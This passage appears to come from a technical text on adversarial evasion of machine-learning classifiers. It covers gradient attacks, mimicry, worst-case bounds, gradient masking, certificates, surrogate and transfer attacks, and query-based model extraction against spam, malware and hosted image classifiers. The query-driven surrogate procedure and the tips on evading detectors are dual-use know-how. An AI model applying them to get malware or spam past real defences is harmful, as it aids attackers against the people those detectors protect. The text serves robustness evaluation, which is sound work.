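A word is present or absent, and a keyword count is a whole number, so a small step along the gradient usually leads to a feature vector that no real file could have. The attacker has to move between feasible neighbours instead. He could compute F for every neighbour and take the best, but with 20,000 words this would take 20,000 evaluations per step.

In their 2014 chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues have the attacker change the feature with the largest gradient component, in absolute value, among those he is allowed to change in the direction that lowers F. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign needed for descent.) A whole step can overshoot a minimum and raise F, so he skips any feature for which that happens and tries the next. For a linear spam filter, this is the same as the earlier procedure of changing words in order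 of weight.

### The mimicry term

Training constrains g only where there are training samples. Far from them, the score can take almost any value, and a descent may drift there and stop on a flat stretch where g is still positive. A surrogate is also least reliable in these regions, because moving a few training samples can change its shape there considerably.

Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective:

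F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The kernel k is large when x is close to xᵢ, and the bandwidth h sets what counts as close. The sum therefore estimates the density of legitimate samples near x. A positive λ favours attack points closer to typical legitimate samples, as when an intruder disguises packets as normal traffic. The term has a noticeable effect only if λ/(nh) is at least comparable with the range of g.

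They illustrated the effect with handwritten digits, using a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images and an attack meant to turn a "3" into a "7". With λ = 0, the score fell quickly and the classifier accepted an image that hardly resembled a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

Mimicry was unnecessary there because plain descent worked without it. It requires extra changes to the sample, and with a tight budget it may make the attacker miss an unusual sample that would have evaded detection. It helps when g is flat, and in the group's tests on malicious PDF files it was essential for many samples when attacking neural networks. Mimicry also changes what the algorithm minimises, so an evaluator interested in the worst case should run the attack with and without it and keep the sample with the lower g.

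### The bound and its conditions

Let x* be the sample with the lowest score in the feasible set for x⁰. Suppose that another attacker, who knows less, produces a sample x′ by attacking a surrogate, querying the target or simply guessing. If he is under the same constraints, x′ lies in the same feasible set, and therefore

g(x*) ≤ g(x′).

If x′ evades, then g(x′) < 0, so g(x*) < 0 and x* evades as well. An attacker who always finds x* therefore succeeds on every sample where the other attacker succeeds, and his evasion rate over any test set is at least as high. This holds however the other attacker found x′, including by luck or a randomised method.

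The same reasoning applies at any threshold. It also applies to any loss that increases as a malicious sample's score falls, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−g)), so x* maximises both the loss and the chance of evasion.

With more than two classes, the input with the highest loss may not evade the classifier. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 34% and two wrong classes 33% each. The label is correct, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.34, or 1.08. At another feasible point, the true class gets 45% and one wrong class gets 55%. The label is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises this loss could choose the first point and fail to evade. To bound the evasion rate, he should maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, as Biggio and Roli do.

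Sources describe the bound from perfect-knowledge attacks in two equivalent ways. Biggio and Roli say these attacks give "empirical upper bounds on the performance degradation", while the 2014 chapter describes a lower bound on the classifier's performance. If a detector catches 95% of malware without an attack and 40% in the worst case, the upper bound on the drop in its detection rate is 55 percentage points, and the lower bound on the rate itself is 40%. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) also uses the bound as a reference point for judging weaker attackers.

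The bound holds only if both attackers have the same goal, the same feasible set and the same target:

- **Goal.** A test in which the attacker wants any wrong label gives no direct figure for an attacker who wants one particular label, though it does give a ceiling. The reverse does not hold, because an attacker who will accept any error has more ways to succeed.
- **Feasible set.** A spammer who may change 30 words can beat an all-knowing one who may change 10. A feasible set that is too generous, for instance because it includes feature vectors that no working program could have, still gives a valid but pessimistic bound. One that leaves out a trick available to real attackers gives no bound on attacks that use it.
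- **Target.** The result applies to the trained classifier in the test. If the designer retrains it or adds a preprocessing step, the old x* may no longer be the best sample.

The bound also does not show how two attackers with limited knowledge compare. The one with more data will usually do better, but is not guaranteed to do so on a particular sample.

### What the search can miss

The proof concerns x*, the true optimum, but a test uses whatever sample the search returns. That sample can have a higher score than x*, so the measured evasion rate is a lower limit on the worst case. A failed attack therefore doesn't give a designer the upper limit needed to know how high the evasion rate can get.

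For the linear classifier above, the gap vanishes because the search reaches the exact optimum. With nonlinear classifiers it can be enormous. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained RBF support vector machines to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits and attacked them with up to 30 gradient steps. These are their results for turning a "1" into a "2":

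| γ | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.11 | 99.7% | 68.9% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% |

The gradient formula explains the collapse. At a squared distance of 40, a support vector's kernel value is about 0.67 when γ is 0.01, but about two billionths when γ is 0.5. The larger γ therefore leaves a wide, almost flat gap between the classes, where the search gets stuck or even moves away from the boundary.

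Han and Rubinstein suggest choosing γ in this way as a defence, but another of their experiments casts doubt on that. On all ten digits with γ = 0.5, gradient descent succeeded on about 24% of samples. Lowering the score of the current class tended to lower the runner-up's score too, which often kept the runner-up from overtaking it. When they followed the gradient of the *ratio* of the two scores instead, success rose to 100% with about the same average change per successful sample, so the classifier was vulnerable even where gradient descent had failed. The ratio method does not work with only two classes, so it cannot show how secure the classifier in the table was. It also does worse when the runner-up's score is negative, which probably explains why it reached only 71.2% on a second set of digits, where gradient descent reached 38.2%.

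### Gradient masking

Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the samples that would fool the classifier. This is called gradient masking, and most defences of this kind looked strong only briefly. An early example is defensive distillation, which trains a network so that its last layer saturates and its gradients vanish or become numerically unstable. According to Biggio and Roli, attackers got round it with surrogates. A surrogate trained in the ordinary way has usable gradients, and samples that fool it often fool the distilled network too.

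In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and whose designers claimed security against white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper describes techniques for defeating each type it found. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because part of the defence is not differentiable. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence randomises the network or its input. Exploding and vanishing gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input.

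A surrogate attack that beats a white-box attack under the same budget is strong evidence of masking. By the proof above, this cannot happen if the white-box search has found the optimum. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) recommends comparing the two attacks for this reason. It treats high accuracy under white-box attack but only fair accuracy under black-box attack as a sign that masking makes a defence look stronger than it is.

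The evaluator should then include successful transferred attacks in the worst-case result, because an attacker with perfect knowledge can also train a surrogate and use any attack available to a weaker attacker. If a white-box attack gets 40 of 100 samples past the classifier, a transferred attack gets 55 past it, and 30 samples are common to both, the evaluator has found successful attacks for 65 samples.

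The absence of such signs is only weak evidence that a defence doesn't mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. They found that five common symptoms of masking don't identify every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

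### Checking whether the attack worked

In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating robustness. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, report that researchers mostly neglected this advice because it was hard to apply, and that a later review found overestimated robustness in 13 defences published after it. The paper proposes a set of automatic checks on the attack, similar to software tests, each of which tests for one known way a gradient attack fails.

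| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | Replace the derivative of the troublesome component with a simple approximation |
| Stochastic gradients | Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random variations |
| Faulty implementation | The attack finds a successful sample but returns a later, unsuccessful one | Keep the best sample found |
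| No convergence | The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Attack not adapted to the defence | The sample fools the model under attack but not the real target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Misclassification out of reach | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The faulty implementation was in the four most widely used attack libraries. The unadapted attack is especially relevant here because it is a form of surrogate attack. When a defence includes a component without a gradient, such as image compression, evaluators sometimes remove it, attack what is left and test the result on the full system. Although they have access to the complete defence, they are running a transfer attack from a poor surrogate. In one such case, the defence labelled 74% of the samples correctly under its original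 transfer test, but only about 1% under an attack that included the compression step.

Running the attack with an unlimited budget is a useful check because the feasible set then contains samples of every class. Successful samples therefore exist, so if the attack finds none, the problem is in the search.

Pintor and colleagues re-ran the evaluations of seven published defences, using 100 test samples for each. For defensive distillation, accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%. Two variants of the same automated attack, which differed only in their loss function, measured that network's accuracy as 99% and 0%. An ensemble's accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of the ten its designers had used. The accuracy of a network with a deliberately jagged loss fell from 67% to 9%. Some warnings were still on for that network, so the true figure may be lower.

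Pintor and colleagues also tried six more recent models known for robustness, and the unlimited attack failed on some samples for each of them. The reported figures may therefore be too favourable, though this doesn't show that the models are weak. They also caution that a stronger attack may still succeed when no warning appears.

### Certified bounds

A better search raises the lower limit on the worst-case evasion rate. To get an upper limit, the evaluator has to prove that no sample in the feasible set scores below some value. Such a proof, called a certificate, holds whatever method the attacker uses. Biggio and Roli mention formal verification of neural networks as one way to get such guarantees.

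The simplest certificates limit how fast the score can change. If g never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then every feasible sample satisfies

g(x) ≥ g(x⁰) − L·d_max.

If the right-hand side is at least 0, evasion is impossible. In the linear example, L is 5 and the certificate covers every budget up to 0.8, which is where the attack begins to work. Usually there is a gap between the largest certified budget and the smallest budget at which the attack works. For an RBF support vector machine, differentiating the kernel gives L = √(2γ/e)·Σαᵢ as a safe value. With the weights αᵢ held fixed, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.5 makes this value about seven times larger, so the guaranteed distance shrinks even though gradient descent starts to fail. This does not prove that the classifier becomes less secure, because the formula is crude and training with a different γ changes the weights.

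Attacks and certificates are most informative when used together. Suppose an attack gets 620 of 1,000 malicious samples through, and a certificate proves that 250 others cannot evade within the budget. The worst-case evasion rate then lies between 62% and 75%. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could settle the remaining 130 samples.

### Reinforcement learning and the white-box result

A recent defence shows how far the measured worst case can be from the true one. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a label, sometimes at random, and gets a reward if the label is right. Their main experiments use a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a white-box attack of 250 projected gradient steps with a Euclidean budget of 7. Under this attack, an ordinary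 network was 5% accurate and the one trained by reinforcement learning was about 56% accurate. Without an attack, the reinforcement-learning network was only about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

They then attacked the ordinary network and tested the resulting samples on the other network. Accuracy fell to 8.29%, compared with 48.84% under the direct white-box attack. Both attacks had the same goal, target and budget, so the worst-case accuracy at this budget is at most 8.29%. For at least 40% of the images, successful samples existed that the white-box attack did not find.

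Their results under a different distance support the same conclusion. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If none of them changes by more than 16/255, the Euclidean distance is at most √3,072 × 16/255, or about 3.48, so every image within this limit is also within a Euclidean budget of 3.5. The gradient attack with the limit on single values left the network with 4.18% accuracy. The one with the Euclidean budget of 3.5 left it with 65.52%, even though it was allowed every image available to the first. If both figures describe the same trained network, its worst-case accuracy is at most 4.18% at a budget of 3.5, and no higher at 7.

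Zou and colleagues found that, during an attack, the gradients of the reinforcement-learning network were about a sixth as long as those of the ordinary one, and successive gradients often pointed in conflicting directions. The attack with a limit on single values uses only the sign of each gradient component, which they think makes it less sensitive to these problems. They also prove that short gradients limit how much the loss can grow along the path of the attack. This result does not cover samples from a surrogate, which take a different path through the feasible set. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes successful samples harder to find but does not remove them, and they leave certified guarantees to future work.

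Zou and colleagues recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attack samples. The combined network did better than adversarial training alone in most of their tests. For example, its accuracy was 38.49%, compared with 25.08%, when no value could change by more than 8/255. However, the white-box test still overestimated its security. At the Euclidean budget of 7, its accuracy was 46.91% under direct attack, but only 22.56% on samples made using an adversarially trained network without reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that attacks designed specifically for their networks might reveal further weaknesses.

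## Collecting surrogate data, and what a mismatch costs

An attacker without the trained classifier needs labelled legitimate and malicious samples to train a surrogate. He needs the samples as feature vectors, so he must have either the original emails, files or packets to extract features from, or a dataset with suitable features already extracted. If his attack includes a mimicry term, he also uses the legitimate samples to find which regions to move towards.

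Malicious samples are often easy to get. Anyone with a mailbox receives spam, and researchers publish collections of malware. But legitimate mail and network traffic are mostly private. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker could capture traffic while the classifier is running, or collect both legitimate mail and spam from another source. For their experiments on PDF files, they combined 500 malicious files from the public Contagio collection with 500 legitimate files from the web, as an attacker could also have done.

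It is harder to know whether surrogate data resemble the target's. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) recall that they set out to test the models of large technology companies but got stuck on how to train a surrogate, because they did not know the companies' training data, class proportions or model architectures.

### The same-distribution assumption

Many tests avoid this problem by assuming that the surrogate data and the target's training data are independent samples from the same distribution p(X, Y). A designer can simulate this by splitting one dataset into disjoint parts. Demontis and colleagues did so with images of handwritten 8s and 9s, training the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on another 5,900. They kept 1,000 for testing and repeated the experiment with ten different splits.

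This arrangement favours the attacker because the two training sets differ only by chance. The same people collected, cleaned and labelled both sets, over the same period and with the same class proportions. A real attacker would have to match all of these conditions through research or luck.

The PDF experiments gave the attacker two further advantages. Biggio and colleagues chose the features, about 100 keywords, from the target's training files and let the attacker use the same list, which told him something about data he was not supposed to have. They also took both the surrogate data and the malicious files for the attack from the test set, so some surrogates may have been trained on the same files the attacker then modified. The result probably overstates what an outsider could do with his own files, though a cautious designer may want to test against such a well-informed attacker.

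### How many samples

An attacker with the right distribution and features may need very few samples. Demontis and colleagues also trained surrogates on only 20% of the surrogate images, or 1,180. Attacks on simple, strongly regularised surrogates (models whose training limits how closely they fit the data) transferred about as well as they did with all 5,900. In the PDF experiments, an attacker with 100 samples did nearly as well as one with perfect knowledge.

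More data cannot completely close the gap between surrogate and white-box attacks. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognition, tested a surrogate trained with the target's own procedure and data, changing only the random seed. Attacks built on this surrogate made the target get between 45% and 53% of words wrong across four settings. White-box attacks produced error rates about 8 to 9 percentage points higher. Since the data were identical, the difference must come from training, which produces different parameters each time.

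### The FAIL experiments

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured what an attacker loses when he lacks one kind of information or control. Their framework, the one the NIST taxonomy refers to, is named after its four dimensions:

- **Features:** which of the target's features the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm he uses for his own model.
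- **Instances:** which labelled training samples he has.
- **Leverage:** which features he can change.

An evaluator decides how to vary each dimension by asking whether, in a given application, some features could stay secret, the attacker has enough samples to train a robust classifier, and changing one feature affects others. A commercial malware detector, for example, might use a published architecture with private training data, and combine known features such as system calls with undisclosed ones such as a file's reputation score.

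The image experiment used a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy. The attack, JSMA, changes pairs of pixels to make the network assign a particular wrong label. Suciu and colleagues ran 100 attacks for each type of attacker and recorded the attacker's perceived success on his own network and his actual success on the target.

| The attacker's position | Perceived success | Achieved success |
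|---|---|---|
| Has the target itself | 80% | 80% |
| Sees only the inner 62% of each image | 86% | 7% |
| Sees only the inner 33% | 67% | 3% |
| Trains a network with one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Trains a network with narrower hidden layers | 82% | 20% |
| Has 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| Has 80% of them, plus 5,000 similar images | 90% | 18% |
| Can change only the inner 18% of each image | 80% | 4% |
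| Can change only the inner 41% | 80% | 34% |
| Can change only the inner 62% | 80% | 80% |

(The text of the study describes the 62% and 33% in the feature tests as the share of pixels removed, but cropping three or six pixels from each edge of a 28-by-28 image leaves about those shares visible.)

Success against the attacker's own network was a very poor predictor of success against the target. The shallower network was the easiest to fool, but an attacker who relied on it would have expected 99 successes and got 10. Knowing only part of the image hurt the attack even more, because the attacker's network had never learned how the target used the missing pixels.

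The effect of missing training images is harder to judge, because the attacker with 80% success had the target itself, whereas the one with 70% of the images had to train a separate network. Suciu and colleagues did not test a separate network with the same architecture and all the images, which is the comparison *TransferBreaker* makes for speech. The attackers with different architectures succeeded at most 20% of the time, even though their training data were not restricted. Much of the fall from 80% to 18% may therefore come simply from having to train a separate network.

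The choice of attack probably matters too. JSMA normally stops as soon as the surrogate gives the intended label, so a small difference between the two networks can make the attack fail on the target. Demontis and colleagues had their attacker use his whole budget, and with two classes there was only one wrong label to aim for. This may help explain why their attacker did well with 1,180 images, while 35,000 of the target's own images were not enough for the attacker using JSMA. Any figure for the number of samples an attacker needs has to specify the attack and the task.

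The malware experiment tested poisoning, so it is only indirect evidence about evasion. The target was Drebin, a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps using 545,333 features. The attacker added harmless-looking apps to Drebin's training data so that the retrained detector would classify one particular malicious app as harmless. He used a surrogate to choose these apps and judge whether they would work. With full knowledge of the system, he succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attempts.

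When the attacker knew only 20% of the features, he perceived 79% of his attempts as successful, but only 3% were. With 60% of the features, the figures were 77% and 12%. Missing data hurt the attacker less than missing features did. With 8,514 apps of his own, drawn from the same distribution as the target's, he perceived 53% of his attempts as successful, and 21% were. With 43,865 apps, the figures were 36% and 29%, so the additional data made his attacks more effective and his estimate of their success more accurate.

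Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret is the most promising defence for a linear classifier, and their image results also support it. But relying on secrecy alone would be security by obscurity, so a designer still needs to test how the classifier performs once an attacker knows the features.

### Data from another source

The attackers in these experiments had samples from the target's distribution. Alecci and colleagues collected separate data for the attacker and the target. Their DUMB framework (Dataset soUrce, Model architecture, Balance) has eight cases, one for each combination of match and mismatch between the surrogate and the target in these three respects.

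They set up three two-class tasks: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task they collected one set of images from Bing and another from Google, removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, and kept 10,000 images per set. On each set they trained three network architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) at four class ratios, from 50:50 to 20:80. This gave 24 models per task, and they used each one as a surrogate against all 24. They ran 12,960 tests in total, using seven optimised attacks and six simple image changes, such as blurring.

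| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class ratio | Share of model pairs | Success of optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 4% | Higher |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 12.5% | Higher |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 8% | Much lower |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 25% | Much lower |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 4% | Higher |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 12.5% | Higher |
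| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 8% | Much lower |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 25% | Much lower |

In C1 the surrogate is the target itself, so the attack is white-box. Architecture made the clearest difference. Attacks did better whenever the surrogate and the target shared an architecture, even if their images came from different search engines, and were often close to failing when the architectures differed. TIFGSM, the strongest attack and the only one designed to transfer between models, succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases on the task of telling men from women.

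The source of the data may matter more than these results suggest. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, so a surrogate and a target with the same architecture probably started from the same public weights. The two datasets were also quite similar. Both came from web search engines, and the same team cleaned them by the same rules. The team checked for duplicates only within each set, so some pictures may have been in both. Datasets differ much more in hate-speech detection, which Alecci and colleagues give as an example. Research groups have built them in such different ways that a model trained on one does poorly on others.

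Their direct test of the data source also cannot show how much the attacker would have gained from matching data, because the surrogate and target never share a source. It compares Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained targets with the reverse, at a class ratio of 20:80. The results were similar for cats and dogs. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained targets worked better, but those targets were less accurate to begin with.

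Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, report attack success rates against five detectors of manipulated faces for four of these cases. Their strongest attack succeeded on 99.6% of images in C1 and 89.8% in C3, where only the architecture differed. The rates for C5 and C7, which they call cross-dataset, were 65.1% and 66.7%. However, they trained every surrogate and every target on the same dataset, and in C5 and C7 only the attacked images came from another one. The lower rates therefore reflect unfamiliar test images and are only weak evidence of how much an attack's success drops when its surrogate is trained on the wrong data.

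### A different class ratio

The attacker's surrogate data may also have different class proportions from the designer's training set. Designers often change these proportions, for example by discarding part of the larger class, and an outsider wouldn't know they had done so.

For a classifier whose score is the log-odds that a sample is malicious, as in logistic regression, the effect is easy to calculate. In the ideal case,

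g(x) = ln [p(x|M) / p(x|L)] + ln [p(M) / p(L)].

The class ratio affects only the last term, which is 0 at 50:50 and ln(20/80), or about −1.39, when 20% of the training samples are malicious. The gradient doesn't change, so the attacker still moves in the right direction, but he misjudges where the boundary is. If he trains a surrogate at 20:80 and the target's designer used 50:50, a sample that scores −0.5 on the surrogate scores about 0.89 on the target, which classifies it as malicious. The opposite mismatch helps him. If the designer sets the threshold to give a fixed false-alarm rate, the shift disappears.

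When a neural network is trained on few samples of one class, attackers may find it easier to get that class mislabelled than the other. Alecci and colleagues examined the TIFGSM attack on the men-and-women task. When the target was trained on a 20:80 mixture of men and women, the attack could make it label men as women whatever the surrogate's class ratio, but making it label women as men was extremely difficult. Many security datasets contain far fewer malicious samples than legitimate ones, so an attacker trying to get malicious samples labelled as legitimate would have the easier task.

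Samples from the larger class also needed bigger changes. An evaluator who tunes one attack strength on both classes together may therefore choose a poor setting for the malicious samples, which are the only ones an evading attacker needs to change.

### Targets trained on attack samples

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with adversarially trained targets. It used nine versions of this defence as well as ordinary training, which gave 240 targets per task and about 130,000 tests. The surrogates had only ordinary training, as if the attacker did not know about the defence.

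In 20.53% of the comparisons, adversarial training made the target more vulnerable. The problem is less serious than this figure suggests, because Marchiori and colleagues measure the relative change in the attack's success rate, so a rise from 2% to 3% counts as a 50% deterioration. Nearly three-quarters of these cases involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than about 20% of the time. For the strongest attacks, the average relative deterioration in these cases was less than 3%.

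In Marchiori and colleagues' results, the data source made little difference overall to whether adversarial training backfired. The four cases with different data sources contain half of the model pairs and 48% of the bad outcomes, whereas the four with different architectures contain two-thirds of the pairs and 81% of the bad outcomes. On the men-and-women task, though, the defence helped considerably less when the data sources differed. Marchiori and colleagues point to C4 and C8 as the cases with the most bad outcomes, at 32.00% and 28.70% of the total, but high shares are to be expected because each case contains a quarter of all pairs.

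The limit was sharper in the deepfake experiments, where Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on samples from three attacks and all five architectures. On images from the dataset used in training, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 85.7% to 5.2% in C1 and from 68.7% to 6.2% in C3. On images from the other dataset, the rate rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.3% in C5 and from 55.8% to 57.0% in C7. Some of these successes may be ordinary detector errors, since the detectors were already less accurate on that dataset. Even so, a designer who tested only on images from the dataset used in training would have thought that the defence had nearly solved the problem.

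### Attacks that need no real data

An attacker with no suitable samples can have a generator network produce artificial inputs, send them to the target, and train a surrogate on the outputs. This can take many queries, because the generator keeps producing new inputs during training. At 200 inputs per step, 5,000 steps would take a million queries, which could be impractical if the service charges for queries or limits them. Simple image changes, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it, need neither data nor queries. In the DUMB experiments, such changes beat the optimised attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, and most often when the surrogate and target had different architectures. An evaluator should include them as a baseline, because a surrogate is only worth training if its attacks work better than these changes.

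### Testing with only one dataset

A designer with a single collection can split it into three parts: one to train the target, one to train surrogates, and one to supply the attack samples. This leaves less data for the target, so the tested classifier differs slightly from the one that will be deployed. The designer could instead train the target on everything except the attack samples and train the surrogate on part of the same data. That keeps the target closer to the deployed version but gives the simulated attacker some of the target's training samples, which few outsiders would have.

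Random splitting cannot show how much a mismatch would weaken the attack, so the designer has to create one. Some kinds are easy to simulate by reducing the surrogate set to a fifth or less, changing its class ratio, or hiding some of the features. If the samples have dates or known origins, the designer can also split by those. For example, a company with mail from two offices could train the filter on one office's mail and the surrogate on the other's. The two offices will still have more in common than the company and a spammer, but the test is harder for the attacker than a random split.

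An attack that succeeds with a small or badly matched surrogate set is a serious warning. The designer learns less from a failed attack, because a real attacker may have better data than the simulation allowed. It also helps to record how often each attack succeeds on the surrogate. When that rate is far above the rate on the target, an attacker without feedback cannot tell which samples will get past the target. This may deter him if a failed attempt would expose him.

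The worst-case test needs no surrogate data, so for that test the designer can keep more of the collection for training.

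## Training the surrogate, with and without queries to the target

Once the attacker has samples, he needs labels for them. He can use each email's true label, spam or legitimate, or he can submit the emails to the target and record its classifications. The two sets of labels differ on the emails that the target misclassifies.

An attacker who trains the surrogate on true labels doesn't need to query the target, so he gives no warning before his first real attempt. But the surrogate then learns the general task without learning the target's particular mistakes. For example, if a spam filter wrongly passes every message that mentions a conference, a surrogate trained on true labels has no basis for learning this. A surrogate trained on the filter's verdicts can learn the mistake, which a spammer could then exploit.

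### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* distinguishes two measures of a copied model. Accuracy is the share of samples that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share of samples to which the copy and the target give the same label, whether or not that label is correct.

With two classes, the surrogate and the target disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the target mislabels 5% of samples and the surrogate 8%, fidelity can be anywhere from 87%, when they never mislabel the same sample, to 97%, when the surrogate mislabels every sample that the target does. A surrogate with no errors would have a fidelity of 95%.

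A surrogate trained on true labels can match the target almost as well as one trained on the target's labels. In the experiment mentioned earlier, with 1.3 million public images, the attacker's best surrogate reached a fidelity of 95.11% with true labels and 96.24% with the target's labels, counting the five most likely classes for each image. With a tenth of the images, the figures were 84.96% and 86.36%. This target was very accurate, so its labels rarely differed from the true ones. Queries should help more against a target that makes more mistakes.

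An attacker with many unlabelled samples needs to query only a few of them, because semi-supervised learning can use the rest without labels. On CIFAR-10, semi-supervised learning reached a fidelity of 88.79% with 250 queries, while ordinary training reached 53.61% with 250 queries and 87.37% with 4,000. However, the attacker in this experiment had all of the target's training images, but not their labels.

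Fidelity also depends on which samples the attacker measures it on. The same study repeatedly trained copies of a clothing classifier on one set of queried labels, changing only the random choices made in training. The copies agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of attack samples and 60.2% of random noise. Fixing the random seeds raised agreement on the attack samples only to 73.6%, because the graphics hardware also introduced small variations. An attacker trying to evade the target uses altered samples, so fidelity measured on ordinary samples overstates how well his surrogate matches the target on the altered ones.

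### Fitting the surrogate to the target's labels

Many learning algorithms choose the parameters ŵ by minimising

R(ŵ) + C Σ ℓ(ŷᵢ, ĝ(xᵢ)).

The first term penalises complicated models. The second sums the losses ℓ for scores ĝ(xᵢ) that disagree with the labels ŷᵢ, and C sets the weight of this sum. When the labels are meant to record the true classes, a designer usually keeps C moderate so that the model does not learn the labels that are wrong. Labels from the target contain no such errors for the attacker, who wants to reproduce the target's outputs even when they are wrong. The attacker can therefore reasonably choose a larger C, although a surrogate that fits more closely does not always produce attacks that transfer better.

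If the target returns scores, the attacker can train the surrogate on those instead of on labels. Unlike the label "spam", a score of "51% spam" shows that a message lies near the boundary. Gradients provide even more information. In preliminary experiments for the same 2019 study, adding a penalty for differences between the two models' gradients raised fidelity on the clothing images from 95% to 96.5%. Few services would reveal their gradients, though.

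An attacker who knows the target's learning algorithm can train the surrogate with the same one. But a decision tree has no usable gradient, so for that target he can train a neural network or logistic regression on the tree's labels instead. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training sample. If he has the training data, he can also replace the choice of one neighbour with an average over all the samples, weighted by closeness, which has a gradient.

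### Choosing what to ask

An attacker who cannot collect many samples has to make up his own queries. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, first tried random noise, but surrogates trained on the answers learned nothing useful, probably because noise looks nothing like real input. They then let the surrogate itself guide the choice of queries:

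1. Collect a small set of realistic samples, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a type of model suited to the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Ask the target for the label of every sample that does not yet have one.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled samples.
5. For each sample x with label c, compute the gradient of the surrogate's output for class c, F_c, and create the new sample x + λ·sign(∇F_c(x)).
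6. Add the new samples to the set and return to step 3, for a fixed number of rounds.

The sign function replaces each component of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so no feature changes by more than λ. Of all changes within that limit, this one should alter the surrogate's output most. If x = (0.2, 0.7), the gradient is (1.3, −0.4) and λ is 0.1, the new sample is (0.3, 0.6), and the output should rise by about 0.1 × (1.3 + 0.4) = 0.17. Querying the target with the new sample then shows whether the two classifiers agree there.

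A positive λ makes the surrogate more confident of the current label, and a negative λ moves the sample towards the surrogate's boundary. In a follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) switched the sign of λ every three rounds. This raised the share of test images that the surrogate and a target network labelled the same way from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suggest that steps in one direction eventually push pixels out of their permitted range, where clipping makes further steps useless.

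The training set doubles in every round, so n starting samples grow to n·2^ρ after ρ rounds. To limit this, the follow-up lets the set double for the first σ rounds and then adds only κ samples per round, each generated from a randomly chosen existing sample, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With 100 starting samples, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. The surrogate then agreed with the target network 82.90% of the time, less than with all the queries but more than under the original method.

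With both changes, neural network surrogates matched four kinds of target on 77% to 83% of the test digits, but matched a decision tree on only 48.62%. Support vector machine surrogates matched another support vector machine on 79.80% of digits, but matched a neural network and a logistic regression on only about 12%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. The support vector machine surrogates used a different rule for choosing queries, which may partly explain the poor results.

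The low match rate does not make the tree secure. In a separate experiment without queries, a tree mislabelled 87.42% of the attack samples made against a logistic regression.

### Tests on hosted classifiers

In 2016, several companies offered to train and host a classifier on data that a customer uploaded, without revealing how it worked. Papernot and colleagues used these services for blind tests. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from a public collection to MetaMind, which returned a classifier that was 94.97% accurate. They trained one surrogate starting from 150 digits in the same collection and another starting from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.

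After six rounds, these surrogates recognised only 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits, but the less accurate one was almost as useful for attacking the MetaMind classifier. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the attack samples made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the second.

The follow-up repeated the test on Amazon's and Google's services with the same limit on pixel changes. The table gives the share of 10,000 attack samples that each service mislabelled.

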